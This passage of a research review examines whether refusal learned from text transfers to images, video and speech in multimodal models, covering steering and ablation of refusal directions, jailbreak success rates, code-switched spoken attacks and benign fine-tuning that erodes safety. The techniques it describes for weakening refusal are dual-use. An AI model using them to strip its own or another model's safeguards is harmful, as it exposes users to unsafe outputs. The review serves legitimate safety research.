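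This is the opposite of what Balaji and colleagues found for harmful requests. Gradient ascent was one of the four methods Liu and colleagues tried, so the choice of method probably isn't the main reason for the difference. A general tendency to decline harmful requests may apply to any input the model recognizes as harmful. A fact about one person is more specific, and a model that no longer produces it in response to the person's name may still produce it when shown their face.

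## Can a refusal direction computed from text steer responses to images and video?

A vision-language model that answers a harmful image usually still has the ability to refuse, but the image doesn't trigger it. Steering might trigger it without retraining. Computing a steering direction from images is difficult because it takes many harmful images that the model refuses, and some models refuse almost none. Zhang and colleagues took their safety direction from text for this reason. D'Incà and colleagues tested how well this kind of vector transfer works within a single model. They computed the direction from written prompts alone and applied it while the model processed images and videos.

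### The first attempt

D'Incà and colleagues started with 100 harmful instructions and 100 ordinary ones. They kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the ordinary ones it answered, and computed the difference of means between the two sets at each layer. They then asked Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 to caption safe and unsafe pictures from ViSU, a collection of about 5,000 matched pairs.

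The steering rule amplifies an activation's existing component along the refusal direction v̂, doubling it at a strength of α = 1. At most layers, the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction computed from text captures some information about harm in images. But steering at the layers that produced the most refusals of unsafe images could also produce many refusals of safe ones. In the most extreme case, layer 10 of Gemma 3, the model refused nearly all safe images. Changing the strength didn't solve the problem. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, a larger α raised refusals of both safe and unsafe images, and Gemma 3 became less safe again at α = 2.

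### Why harmless pictures get refused

The rule is meant to push harmless inputs away from refusal, but this relies on their component along v̂ being negative, which is often not the case for images. D'Incà and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe images had a large positive component. An image seems to add a roughly constant vector to the activation that points partly toward refusal.

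The effect score is the average cosine similarity between unsafe images and the direction v̂, minus the average for safe images. A useful direction should give a clearly positive score. The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let v̂ = (1, 0), and suppose a safe image has the activation (2.5, 2) and an unsafe image has the activation (5, 2). Their components along v̂ are 2.5 and 5, both positive. With α = 1, the rule moves the safe image's activation to (5, 2), where the unsafe image's activation started, and moves the unsafe image's activation to (10, 2).

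D'Incà and colleagues estimated the constant vector by averaging the activations of randomly colored images, which have the form of a picture but no content. They then subtracted this average from each image's activations, a step they call re-centering. If the average is (3, 2), subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0) for the safe image and (2, 0) for the unsafe one. Only the unsafe image now has a positive component, so only it should be steered. Re-centering raised the separation score across layers in all three models, and it requires no harmful images.

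The method also needs very few harmless images. The main experiments used 128 colored images, but using only eight lowered Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on unsafe images from 78.5% to just 77.8%. Molmo2, a fourth model, had the largest drop, from 68.1% to 63.7%.

Re-centering assumes that a colored image represents an ordinary photograph well. In the example, a harmless photograph at (3.4, 2) would still have a component of 0.4 after the subtraction, so the method would steer it toward refusal. Some over-refusal remained after re-centering.

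### From re-centering to MARS

D'Incà and colleagues built re-centering into a method called modality-agnostic refusal steering, or MARS. It adds a one-sided gate, a limit on the size of the push, and a rule for choosing the layer. If h_c is the re-centered activation, the gate computes

s = max(0, h_c·v̂) v̂

This is zero for any input on the harmless side, so MARS leaves the safe image in the example unchanged. For the unsafe image, s = (2, 0).

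The size of the push depends on two averages computed from text, one for prompts the model accepted and one for prompts it refused. MARS measures the distance from h_c to each and takes the smaller, r. It then moves the activation by that distance toward refusal:

h + (r / ‖s‖) s

The aim is to keep the result in a region that the text data covers. Suppose the two averages are (−1, 0) for accepted prompts and (4, 0) for refused ones. The unsafe image at (2, 0) is 3 from the first average and 2 from the second, so r = 2. Its original activation moves from (5, 2) to (7, 2), which is (4, 0) in re-centered coordinates, the same point as the average refused prompt.

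Dividing by the length of s gives the push length r, however small the positive component is. An image at (0.1, 0) is 1.1 away from the accepted average, so it moves by 1.1, eleven times its component along v̂. The gate is therefore all or nothing, and a harmless image gets a full push if an error in re-centering puts it just past zero.

MARS chooses one layer per model, again from text. It scores each layer on three things:

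- how closely the refusal direction matches one computed from a second set of prompts;
- how accurately new prompts can be sorted into safe and unsafe by their distance to each average;
- how far safe prompts lie, on average, on the harmless side of the midpoint between the two averages.

MARS puts the scores on a common scale, adds them, and selects the layer with the highest total. In the five models tested, the selected layers were between 22 and 26. During generation, MARS steers only the first new token, because the opening of an answer largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

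### Results on images

The table shows each model before and after MARS. MMMU is a test of college-level questions about pictures.

| Model | Unsafe images refused (%) | Safe images refused (%) | MMMU accuracy (%) | Unsafe videos refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 | not tested |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 | 28.8 → 69.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
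| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 | 26.2 → 78.2 |

This is a good trade-off for four of the five models, though a 10.3% refusal rate on harmless pictures would annoy users of InternVL 3.5. The exception is Qwen3.5, which lost a quarter of its MMMU score. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal, yet the model refused to caption only 0.6% of safe pictures, so a captioning test alone would not have revealed the drop.

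Re-centering accounts for much of the method's selectivity. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9%. Qwen3-VL showed more of a tradeoff, as dropping re-centering raised refusals of unsafe images from 78.5% to 97.9% and refusals of safe ones from 2.2% to 14.8%. Steering every layer instead of one reduced refusals of unsafe images to almost zero in Gemma 3 and Molmo2. The gate mattered least, since removing it hardly changed the refusal rates and lowered scores on a harder version of MMMU by half a point to about two points.

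These refusal rates come from matching stock phrases, so they may overstate how many answers were safe. On HADES, a benchmark that pairs harmful images with requests for instructions, MARS raised InternVL 3.5's refusal rate from 16.7% to 88.3%, but a safety classifier rated only 79.8% of the answers safe. At least 8.5% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe. Some of these ratings may be wrong, because the classifier couldn't see the images and relied on a written description of the harmful request.

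The method can also recover some safety in a model with weak text safeguards. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, so D'Incà and colleagues had to compute its refusal direction from those 33. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate by 28.1 points on the unsafe ViSU images and by 32.1 points on HADES.

D'Incà and colleagues didn't compare their direction with a random one, so their results alone can't rule out that any push of that size would produce refusals. Zhang and colleagues did run such a control, and only pushes along the text-derived direction caused refusals on most harmless image inputs. They also found that the direction carries over to images better than the push size, because the size needed to produce a refusal differed between text and images. A fixed push tuned on text can therefore be too weak or too strong for images even when its direction is right.

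That may be one reason why earlier steering methods reduced general performance. Zhang and colleagues tested four that shift activations along a precomputed direction. On average across four models, these methods raised refusals of harmful image prompts from 38% to between 56% and 63%, and lowered scores on MMBench, a general vision test, by 21% to 32%. MARS's results on MMMU look much better, but nobody has yet tested it on the same models and benchmarks as these four methods.

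### Video

Safety data is even scarcer for video than for images, so a direction that works without it would be especially useful. D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS on Video-SafetyBench, which pairs 2,264 unsafe videos with innocent-sounding requests. MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate by 59.4 points and those of Qwen3.5 and Molmo2 by at least 40 points each. All the videos were unsafe, so the test doesn't measure how often the steered models would refuse harmless ones.

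Steering raised InternVL 3.5's refusal rate on unsafe videos only from 4.7% to 11.9%, and the rate didn't exceed 22% in any of the 13 categories of harm. A safeguard that misses 88% of unsafe videos isn't much use, although D'Incà and colleagues note that the new rate is 2.5 times the original, a relative gain similar to that in other models. The same model had refused 70.4% of unsafe images after steering, so its results on images didn't predict its results on video well.

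An alternative method, SASA, trains a safety classifier on the model's activations using multimodal data and substitutes a refusal when it detects a problem. It reached 76.9% on the same videos with InternVL 3.5, so the activations probably contain a usable sign of harm that the text direction misses. The ranking was reversed on Qwen3-VL, where SASA reached 40.3% and MARS 88.2%, so training on multimodal data does not guarantee good results either.

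*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined why video models need additional steering to refuse. The six models it tested labeled the main attributes of harmful videos with 81% to 96% accuracy, so most failures to refuse weren't caused by failures to recognize the content. For the same videos, the models refused 53.1% of the time on average when the written request was openly harmful, but 14.2% when it only sounded innocent.

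The researchers then projected activations onto a refusal direction. In every model, a harmful video with an innocent request scored lower than a harmful request in text alone. In MiniCPM-o, for instance, the average score was 10.8 for the video and 42.0 for the text. This fits the idea that the video produces a signal too weak to cause a refusal, which steering could amplify. But it isn't a clean test, because the researchers fitted their direction on a mixture of text and image data. Also, none of their four conditions used a harmless video, so the scores may partly reflect the constant effect of adding any video, which re-centering is meant to remove.

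### Is fitting on text too blunt?

MARS uses text to find the direction, but it corrects for images before applying it. Wang and colleagues tested what happens without a correction. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, adapted AurA, an earlier method for reducing toxic output from text models. It dampens individual neurons instead of adding a direction. For each neuron, it measures a, the probability that the neuron's peak activation is higher on a random toxic example than on a random harmless one. Neurons with a above 0.5 are multiplied by

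λ = 2(1 − a)

A neuron with a = 0.5 separates the two kinds of example no better than chance and keeps its full activation. A neuron with a = 0.8 keeps 40% of its activation, and one with a = 1 is switched off.

The researchers applied two versions to LLaVA-1.5, one fitted on text alone and the other, called SGM, on pairs of images and text. Both reduced the harmful rate on 313 test prompts to 0.06, from about 0.45 for the unmodified model. But 161 of the text version's 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for SGM, and its median answer was 23 tokens long instead of 88. On MM-Vet, a general vision test, the text version kept 78.7% of the original score and SGM kept 92.9%.

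Wang and colleagues conclude that the text-fitted version suppresses generation too strongly and makes the model stop early, noting that it raised the probability of ending the answer at the first step. But that probability was below 0.1%, so it can't explain 161 short answers by itself. Modality may also not be the only difference between the versions. SGM's fitting data included pictures from the benchmark used for testing, though not the same examples, and this could have given it an advantage over a version fitted on unrelated text.

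*Steering to Say No* (2026) finds that vision contributes only weakly to the shift toward refusal unless the steering method is trained to rely more on the image. To train it that way, the paper computes a shift from images alone, by comparing images the model should refuse with images it should accept. It then penalizes the steering method for shifting in a different direction, with a penalty of 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two shifts. This training requires examples of images to refuse, which MARS was designed to do without.

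### Correcting text and image activations separately

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much each modality contributes. Their method, CARE, works in the middle layers and builds one set of harmful directions from image tokens and another from text tokens. For each set, it solves

C_m u = λ C_b u

where C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices of activations on malicious and benign inputs. A covariance matrix records how much activations vary along each direction, so a large λ marks a direction u along which malicious inputs vary much more than benign ones. If the variances along one axis are 9 and 1, then λ = 9. If they are 4 and 4 along another, λ = 1, and CARE would remove the first axis before the second.

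A refusal direction uses only the difference between the groups' averages. CARE subtracts each group's own average before computing the covariances, so that difference does not affect u. During generation, CARE removes the components along the harmful directions and adds back part of a typical benign activation. It does this separately with the image and text directions, then blends the two results with weights that depend on how strongly each correction changes the activation.

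The table gives attack success on Qwen2.5-VL with different parts of CARE switched on. The last column is for images altered to provoke toxic answers.

| Directions removed | JailbreakV (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) | Altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 36.3 | 61.1 |
| Random | 22.3 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Text only | 10.7 | 26.7 | 46.1 |
| Image only | 14.3 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Text and image | 6.6 | 8.7 | 4.6 |

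Removing random directions did not help, so the effect depends on which directions CARE removes. The text correction helped most on JailbreakV, where the written question usually reveals the harm. On MM-SafetyBench, it achieved about a third of the full method's reduction. With the text correction, attacks using altered images still succeeded 46.1% of the time. The pattern was the same for LLaVA-OneVision. The full method lowered MM-Vet scores by 5.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2% for LLaVA-OneVision.

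These results suggest that text-based corrections miss some harms that depend on the image. They don't show that a direction computed from text-only prompts, like the one in MARS, would miss the same harms, because Fu and colleagues computed their text directions from the text tokens of combined image-and-text attacks, and removed variation instead of pushing the model toward refusal.

A direction fitted on image tasks can also be imprecise. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) derives one from model behavior on questions that the image lacks the information to answer. In most conditions, adding it produced more refusals for lack of evidence, as intended. But it also produced generic refusals and turned some of the original refusals into answers.

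### Directions that work in one mode of interaction

A direction can fail to transfer even when the modality stays the same. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same harmful image-and-text requests either directly or after it had solved a harmless visual puzzle by calling an image tool and receiving a picture back. Solving the puzzle first lowered attack success from 34.2% to 22.3%. In tests on the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the content of the returned picture hardly mattered, and even random noise lowered attack success.

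For each setting, the researchers computed a safety direction by subtracting the average activation for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones. The tool direction was better at telling safe from unsafe answers. Its AUC, the probability that a random safe answer scores higher than a random unsafe one, was 0.94 at the best layer, compared with 0.85 for the direct one. It was nevertheless the worse direction to transfer:

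| Setting | Change to activations | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Add direct direction | 36.6 → 23.8 |
| Direct | Add tool direction | 36.6 → 34.5 |
| Tool | Add direct direction | 19.8 → 11.9 |
| Tool | Subtract direct direction | 24.8 → 31.7 |
| Tool | Subtract tool direction | 21.0 → 26.4 |

The direct direction affected behavior in both the direct and tool settings. The tool direction affected behavior in the tool setting but barely helped in the direct one. So a direction that separates safe from unsafe behavior very well in one setting can still be nearly useless for steering in another.

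The numbers are rough. Tian and colleagues used 202 questions, so the fall from 36.6% to 34.5% is about four answers. Five runs of the unmodified tool setting gave attack success rates from 17.3% to 24.8%, which is why the starting points in the table differ. The changes in the rows labeled "direct direction" may not be due to that direction alone, because according to the paper's appendix, those experiments held it at a fixed strength and varied the amount of the tool direction added alongside it. This problem doesn't affect the most important result for anyone hoping to compute a safety direction once and use it everywhere, which is that the tool direction has a weak effect in the direct setting.

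## Does refusal carry over from text to speech?

Audio language models, like vision-language models, contain a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. But speech is closer to text than images are, because a spoken request can be written down word for word. If the model turns the sound into something like an internal transcript, its text safeguards might apply almost unchanged.

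### How often models refuse spoken requests

*AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of audio language models, includes a set of spoken harmful prompts from earlier research on voice attacks against GPT-4o. It also tests three simple systems in which a speech recognizer transcribes the audio and GPT-4o answers the transcript.

| System | Prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | 99.4 |
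| Whisper-1, then GPT-4o | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe, then GPT-4o | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, then GPT-4o | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 51.1 |

All three transcribe-first systems use GPT-4o, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o Audio, and the difference in refusal rates is tiny. The results don't show that transcribing first would help Gemini or Qwen. The benchmark also gives no refusal rates for written versions of the prompts, so Gemini's safeguards may be weak against this kind of request in any form. *AHELM* also points out that OpenAI may have fixed this specific weakness after the original attacks became public.

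Some newer refusal rates are much higher. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on 100 harmful spoken requests in each of five European languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 97.1% of them, Qwen3-Omni 94.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni 89.4%. The prompts differ from those in the earlier benchmark, so the increase for Gemini doesn't show that Google improved the model. Newer models didn't always refuse more often. Gemma 4 refused 75.0%, compared with 95.0% for the older Gemma 3n.

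*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested coverage transfer directly by giving 12 models the same 246 plain harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech. Average attack success was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech. This 4.5-point gap is smaller than the 31.6-point fall in refusals that Zhang and colleagues found when they moved part of a request into an image, but the two studies used different measures.

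The average combines differences in both directions. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 gave harmful answers more often to speech than to text, while SpeechGPT and Spirit LM did the opposite, apparently because they understand speech poorly. Peng and colleagues also suggest that text safeguards carry over better when a model converts speech into discrete tokens instead of continuous features. But SpeechGPT and Spirit LM are two of the three open token-based models they tested, so poor speech comprehension could explain some of that pattern.

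*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate for plain harmful speech, averaging 7.1% across ten open models. The two studies used different prompts and models, so their figures don't show a trend.

### Speech that mixes languages

Ceccatelli and colleagues also translated parts of each request to produce sentences that mix two languages, as bilingual speakers often do. Native speakers checked the text and the synthetic speech. The table shows refusal rates for six of the nine models and the average for all nine.

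| Model | One language (%) | English and another (%) | Two languages, no English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.6 | 91.3 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.0 | 66.8 | 58.0 |
| SALMONN | 72.0 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Voxtral Small | 51.4 | 47.5 | 37.7 |
| Average of nine | 81.5 | 79.3 | 69.8 |

Mixing English with another language had little effect on refusals on average, but mixing two other languages lowered them by 11.8 points. Harmful answers rose by only 4.5 points, from 16.4% to 20.9%, as most of the lost refusals became irrelevant or confused answers. SALMONN showed the opposite pattern, but it is a poor example of safety because it also refused 61.8% of harmless requests in a single language. The refusal counts include empty outputs, which may make some models look safer than they are.

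The models also understood mixed speech less well. They complied with 70.9% of harmless requests in one language and 55.7% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that confusion alone would reduce harmful answers, so the increase must come from weaker safeguards. This is plausible, but a model might understand enough of a request to answer it and still miss the word that makes it harmful. The effect may also not be specific to speech. Earlier research found that mixing languages weakens refusal in text models, and this experiment had no written condition for comparison.

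Results from one model in the study show that transcribing speech first doesn't guarantee safety. Audio Flamingo 3 tended to describe the recordings instead of answering them, so the researchers had it transcribe each one and respond to the transcript. It refused 66.4% of requests in a single language and 44.7% of those that mixed two languages other than English.

### Harmless training can weaken refusal

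If a model's refusals of spoken requests come from text training, further training on speech might disturb them. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models on ordinary spoken questions and answers, keeping the audio encoders frozen. Some training sets were random samples, while others contained the harmless recordings that the model's own encoder represented most similarly to harmful requests. The table shows attack success on 520 harmful spoken requests.

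| Model | Before training (%) | Random quarter of the data (%) | Random three quarters (%) | Most similar quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 32.7 | 58.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 30.1 |

The highest attack success rate was 87.1%, for Kimi-Audio trained on recordings chosen by the similarity of their transcripts. But individual figures are erratic. Training Kimi-Audio on a random half of the data lowered attack success to 2.9%, while training it on a random three quarters raised it to 32.7%.

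Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on written transcripts of the same recordings to test whether the sound itself mattered. For Audio Flamingo 3, fine-tuning on a quarter of the data raised attack success to 20.2% when the data was speech but lowered it to 2.1% when it was text. For Qwen2.5-Omni, attack success was higher after text (16.4%) than after speech (9.4%). The researchers attribute this difference to the connecting modules, because Audio Flamingo 3 compresses its audio features and Qwen2.5-Omni passes them on largely unchanged. This explanation is still a guess, because the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

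They also computed a difference-of-means refusal direction in each original model, using the requests it had refused and those it had answered. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on speech greatly reduced the activations' component along this direction in layers 20 to 26, while training on text preserved it. The Qwen2.5-Omni direction is much less reliable because that model had answered only one of the 520 requests, so one of the two means was computed from a single example.

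Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer refuse. The frozen encoder ensures that the language model receives the same signal as before, but the model may no longer recognize that signal as harmful. Better evidence is that attack success fell close to zero when a written system prompt told the fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests. A model that couldn't recognize harm would struggle to follow that instruction, unless it refused almost everything.

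### Is refusal in the audio front end or the language model?

The behavioral results fit the idea that audio models inherit refusal from text, but they don't show which part of the model refusal depends on. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) tested this by ablating directions at different points. Its main model was Qwen2.5-Omni, in which a projector passes the encoder's output to a 28-layer language model.

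They measured the effect with a first-token refusal margin. Before choosing its first word, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Refusals tend to open with words such as "I" or "Sorry", and helpful answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here". If z_t is the logit of token t, the margin is

G = log Σ exp(z_t) over refusal openers − log Σ exp(z_t) over compliance openers

Suppose "I" scores 8 and "Sorry" scores 6, while "Sure" scores 3 and "Here" scores 2. With only these four tokens, G is 8.13 − 3.31 = 4.82, so the refusal openers are together about 123 times as likely as the others. A margin of zero means the two groups are equally likely.

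Foo and Lee used 588 pairs of spoken requests in 14 categories of harm. They took the harmful requests from text safety benchmarks and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject. For instance, they paired a request to write malware with one about how security teams contain it. Matching the subjects makes it harder for a direction to separate harmful from harmless requests by topic alone.

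As a further check, they fitted the directions on ten categories and tested them on 238 pairs from the other four, which covered drugs, cybercrime, biological and chemical harm, and fraud. They also repeated the test leaving out one category at a time. They fitted a direction at each site and removed it only there, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose one direction and removed it at every layer. The table shows the change in the margin on harmful requests from the four unseen categories.

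| Where the direction was removed | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Ablating the direction at layer 16 moved the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so the model went from strongly favoring refusal openers to slightly favoring other openers. Removing random directions changed the average margin by at most 0.02 at any site. When Foo and Lee restored each request's original component along the direction, they recovered an average of 95% of the lost margin.

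The projector result applies only to a direction fitted on the average over all audio frames. The layer-16 direction was fitted at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer, but the projector has no such position. The ablation could have missed information about harm that is spread across frames or encoded nonlinearly. The model does use the audio pathway, since setting the encoder's output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 clips.

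### The same direction in text and speech

Foo and Lee then gave the language model the same requests as text, bypassing the speech encoder, and fitted another direction at layer 16. The directions transferred strongly between speech and text within this one model. On spoken requests, removing the text direction had 0.99 times the effect of removing the speech direction. On written requests, removing the speech direction had 0.73 times the effect of removing the text direction.

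The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, or about 40 degrees apart, so they are clearly related but not identical. Their effects could still be almost equal if the later layers rely mainly on the part they share. For images, D'Incà and colleagues had to re-center the activations before a text direction could separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. Foo and Lee needed no such correction for speech, but their task was easier because they tested whether ablation would weaken refusal, not whether steering would leave responses to harmless requests unchanged.

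Shared wording might explain the transfer, since every clip was a synthetic voice reading a written prompt word for word. To test this, Foo and Lee paraphrased 47 requests to share few words with the originals. Ablation still had 0.75 times as much effect on the paraphrases as on the originals. Even so, the model may be turning the speech into an internal transcript and refusing that. This would help refusal cover ordinary speech, but it would be little evidence about how the model handles harm conveyed by tone of voice or other sounds. Foo and Lee also didn't test recordings of people.

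### What the margin does and doesn't measure

The main effect also depends heavily on the harmless examples used to fit the direction. Foo and Lee generated these examples from templates, whereas the harmful requests were direct commands, so the direction may partly capture the form of the request. When they refitted it with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. The effect at layer 8 was only −0.03 after refitting, so the two layers still differed. They therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harm.

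A direction can also separate harmful from harmless requests but have little effect on refusal. At layer 8, the direction separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.997), yet removing it barely changed the margin. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed the margin by −6.01. Later layers may compensate when only one early layer is altered, but this test can't show whether they do, because removing the direction at layer 15 alone also has a large effect. Since such compensation is possible, the single-layer results show which layers the margin depends on, but not where the model computes refusal.

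Changing the first token's margin doesn't necessarily change the answer. Foo and Lee repeated the ablation on other models and had a classifier judge the complete responses.

| Model | Margin before | Change at the audio interface | Change in the language model | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −0.013 | −7.10 | 75 |
| Voxtral Mini | 4.08 | −0.004 | −5.56 | 49 |
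| Ultravox | 13.12 | +0.40 | −7.69 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −0.07 | −6.03 | 0 |

The contrast between the interface and the language model appears in all four models, but the effect on answers ranges from large to none. The models' starting margins may explain this range. Subtracting the change from the starting margin leaves Ultravox at about 5.4 and DeSTA2.5 at about 2.2, both still in favor of refusal, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral end up below zero. This calculation is rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

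DeSTA2.5 is especially useful because its unmodified language model receives a written transcript alongside the audio features, so it can refuse the text directly, much like a transcribe-first system. Voxtral is weaker evidence because it refused only 60% of harmful requests to begin with. In a fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, the largest effect was again in the language model, but Foo and Lee fitted and tested the direction on the same 41 refused requests.

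### When directions computed from speech make models less safe

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a conflicting conclusion. They argue that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering and that the direction should come from text. They tried two vectors computed from spoken requests. The first is the average activation for safe requests minus the average for harmful ones. The second uses only harmful requests, and is the average for those the model refused minus the average for those it answered.

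Their own method, SARSteer, begins with a harmful spoken request and a short written instruction. It adds a written refusal, "I cannot assist with that", and measures how the activation changes:

v = mean(harmful speech + refusal text) − mean(harmful speech)

Both sides of the comparison use the same speech, so most of what is specific to the recording should cancel out. The resulting direction is not quite text-only, because the researchers compute it while the model is processing speech.

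Adding v directly also made the models refuse harmless requests. To reduce this, Lin and colleagues collected activations for 100 safe spoken requests and used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which the activations varied most. They then removed v's components along those directions. In two dimensions, if v = (3, 4) and activations for safe requests vary mainly along (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). During generation, they added a tenth of the remaining vector to the activations.

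The table shows attack success on 250 spoken requests.

| Model | No steering (%) | Safe minus harmful (%) | Refused minus answered (%) | SARSteer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |

SARSteer reduced attack success in every model, though only slightly in Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. With SARSteer, the three newest models refused at most 1.6% of safe requests. A defensive prompt called AdaShield reduced attack success further in all three, but made them refuse about 54% or 55% of safe requests. A written instruction can therefore restore refusal but make a model much less useful, which is a reason for caution about the system prompt that restored refusal in the fine-tuned models.

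### Reconciling the two accounts

Much of the apparent conflict with Foo and Lee comes from a difference in sign. Their direction is harmful minus harmless, and adding it raises the refusal margin. The "safe minus harmful" vector points the opposite way, so adding it should make a model refuse less, as it did in all five models. This result suggests that speech activations can steer behavior, and that the vector was added with the wrong sign.

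The "refused minus answered" vector is a more serious problem because it does point toward refusal but still made four of the five models less safe, possibly because refused and answered requests differ in subject or wording and the vector captures those differences too. In Qwen3-Omni, which rarely gave harmful answers, the answered group was probably very small. But this vector worked better than SARSteer in Voxtral, so directions computed from speech don't always fail.

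Lin and colleagues explain the failures differently. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen2-Audio's activations, harmful and safe speech formed separate groups from the early layers onward, while harmful and safe written requests overlapped in the early layers and separated later. The researchers infer that harmful and safe speech share no region through which steering could move a harmful request toward a safe one.

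The early separation agrees with Foo and Lee, who could tell harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly at layer 8. But separation doesn't prevent steering, since a difference of means requires the groups to have different averages. Foo and Lee's speech direction strongly affected the margin at layer 16, where the groups were also separate. A better explanation, based on their layer-8 result, is that early differences between harmful and harmless speech may have little to do with refusal.

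Lin and colleagues also report centered kernel alignment, which was 0.06 between harmful and safe speech and 0.67 between harmful and safe text. This measure compares the pattern of similarities within each group after subtracting the group's average. If harmful speech were safe speech plus a constant vector, the score would be 1 regardless of the vector's length. The low score for speech therefore shows that the two groups are organized differently, but it doesn't measure the distance between them or show that steering can't work.

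A direct test would be to add Foo and Lee's speech direction, with its original sign, at a middle layer while the model processes spoken harmful requests, and then judge the complete answers. Neither study reports this test. Foo and Lee added the direction on harmless requests, which raised the margin by 7.24. Lin and colleagues judged complete answers but used the opposite sign.

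## Do safeguards learned in text govern the images a unified model generates?

Text-only unlearning probably worked for image inputs because the models still answered in text, using the language model that the training had changed. A unified multimodal model can answer with an image instead. For a text safeguard to cover that image, the model must connect what it can draw with the words it learned to refuse, and the training's effect must reach whatever part produces the image.

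### Models that can draw what they can't describe

Aerni and colleagues use the term modal aphasia for a model's inability to put into words what it can draw. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw the posters of nine famous films from memory and, in separate conversations without images, to describe the same posters in writing. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a checklist for each poster and graded both versions, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The descriptions failed 45% of the checklist items, and the drawings failed about 6%. About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, although the prompt had asked the model to put accuracy before completeness.

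The size of this gap depends partly on how the researchers built the checklists. When they found a serious invention on a first reading, such as a character who isn't on the poster, they added an item for it. Almost all of these inventions came from the descriptions, so the checklists included mistakes that the descriptions were already known to contain. But smaller errors were also about five times as common in the descriptions as in the pictures. Posters are a favorable case for finding the effect, because people often see them but rarely describe them in detail. The other commercial models the researchers tried couldn't reproduce the posters at all, so this part of the evidence comes from a single system.

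To control what the models learned, Aerni and colleagues fine-tuned two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on 600 portraits of fictional people with invented names. They trained only the language backbone, so anything the models learned was stored in weights that also produce text. Afterward, both models drew the named people fairly accurately. When answering multiple-choice questions about the same people's hair, eyes and accessories, they were about a third as accurate, barely better than guessing.

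A second experiment used invented words for shapes, colors, positions and patterns. The models could draw combinations they hadn't seen in training, so they had learned how to draw what each word meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but did worse than chance when asked in text which position a word referred to.

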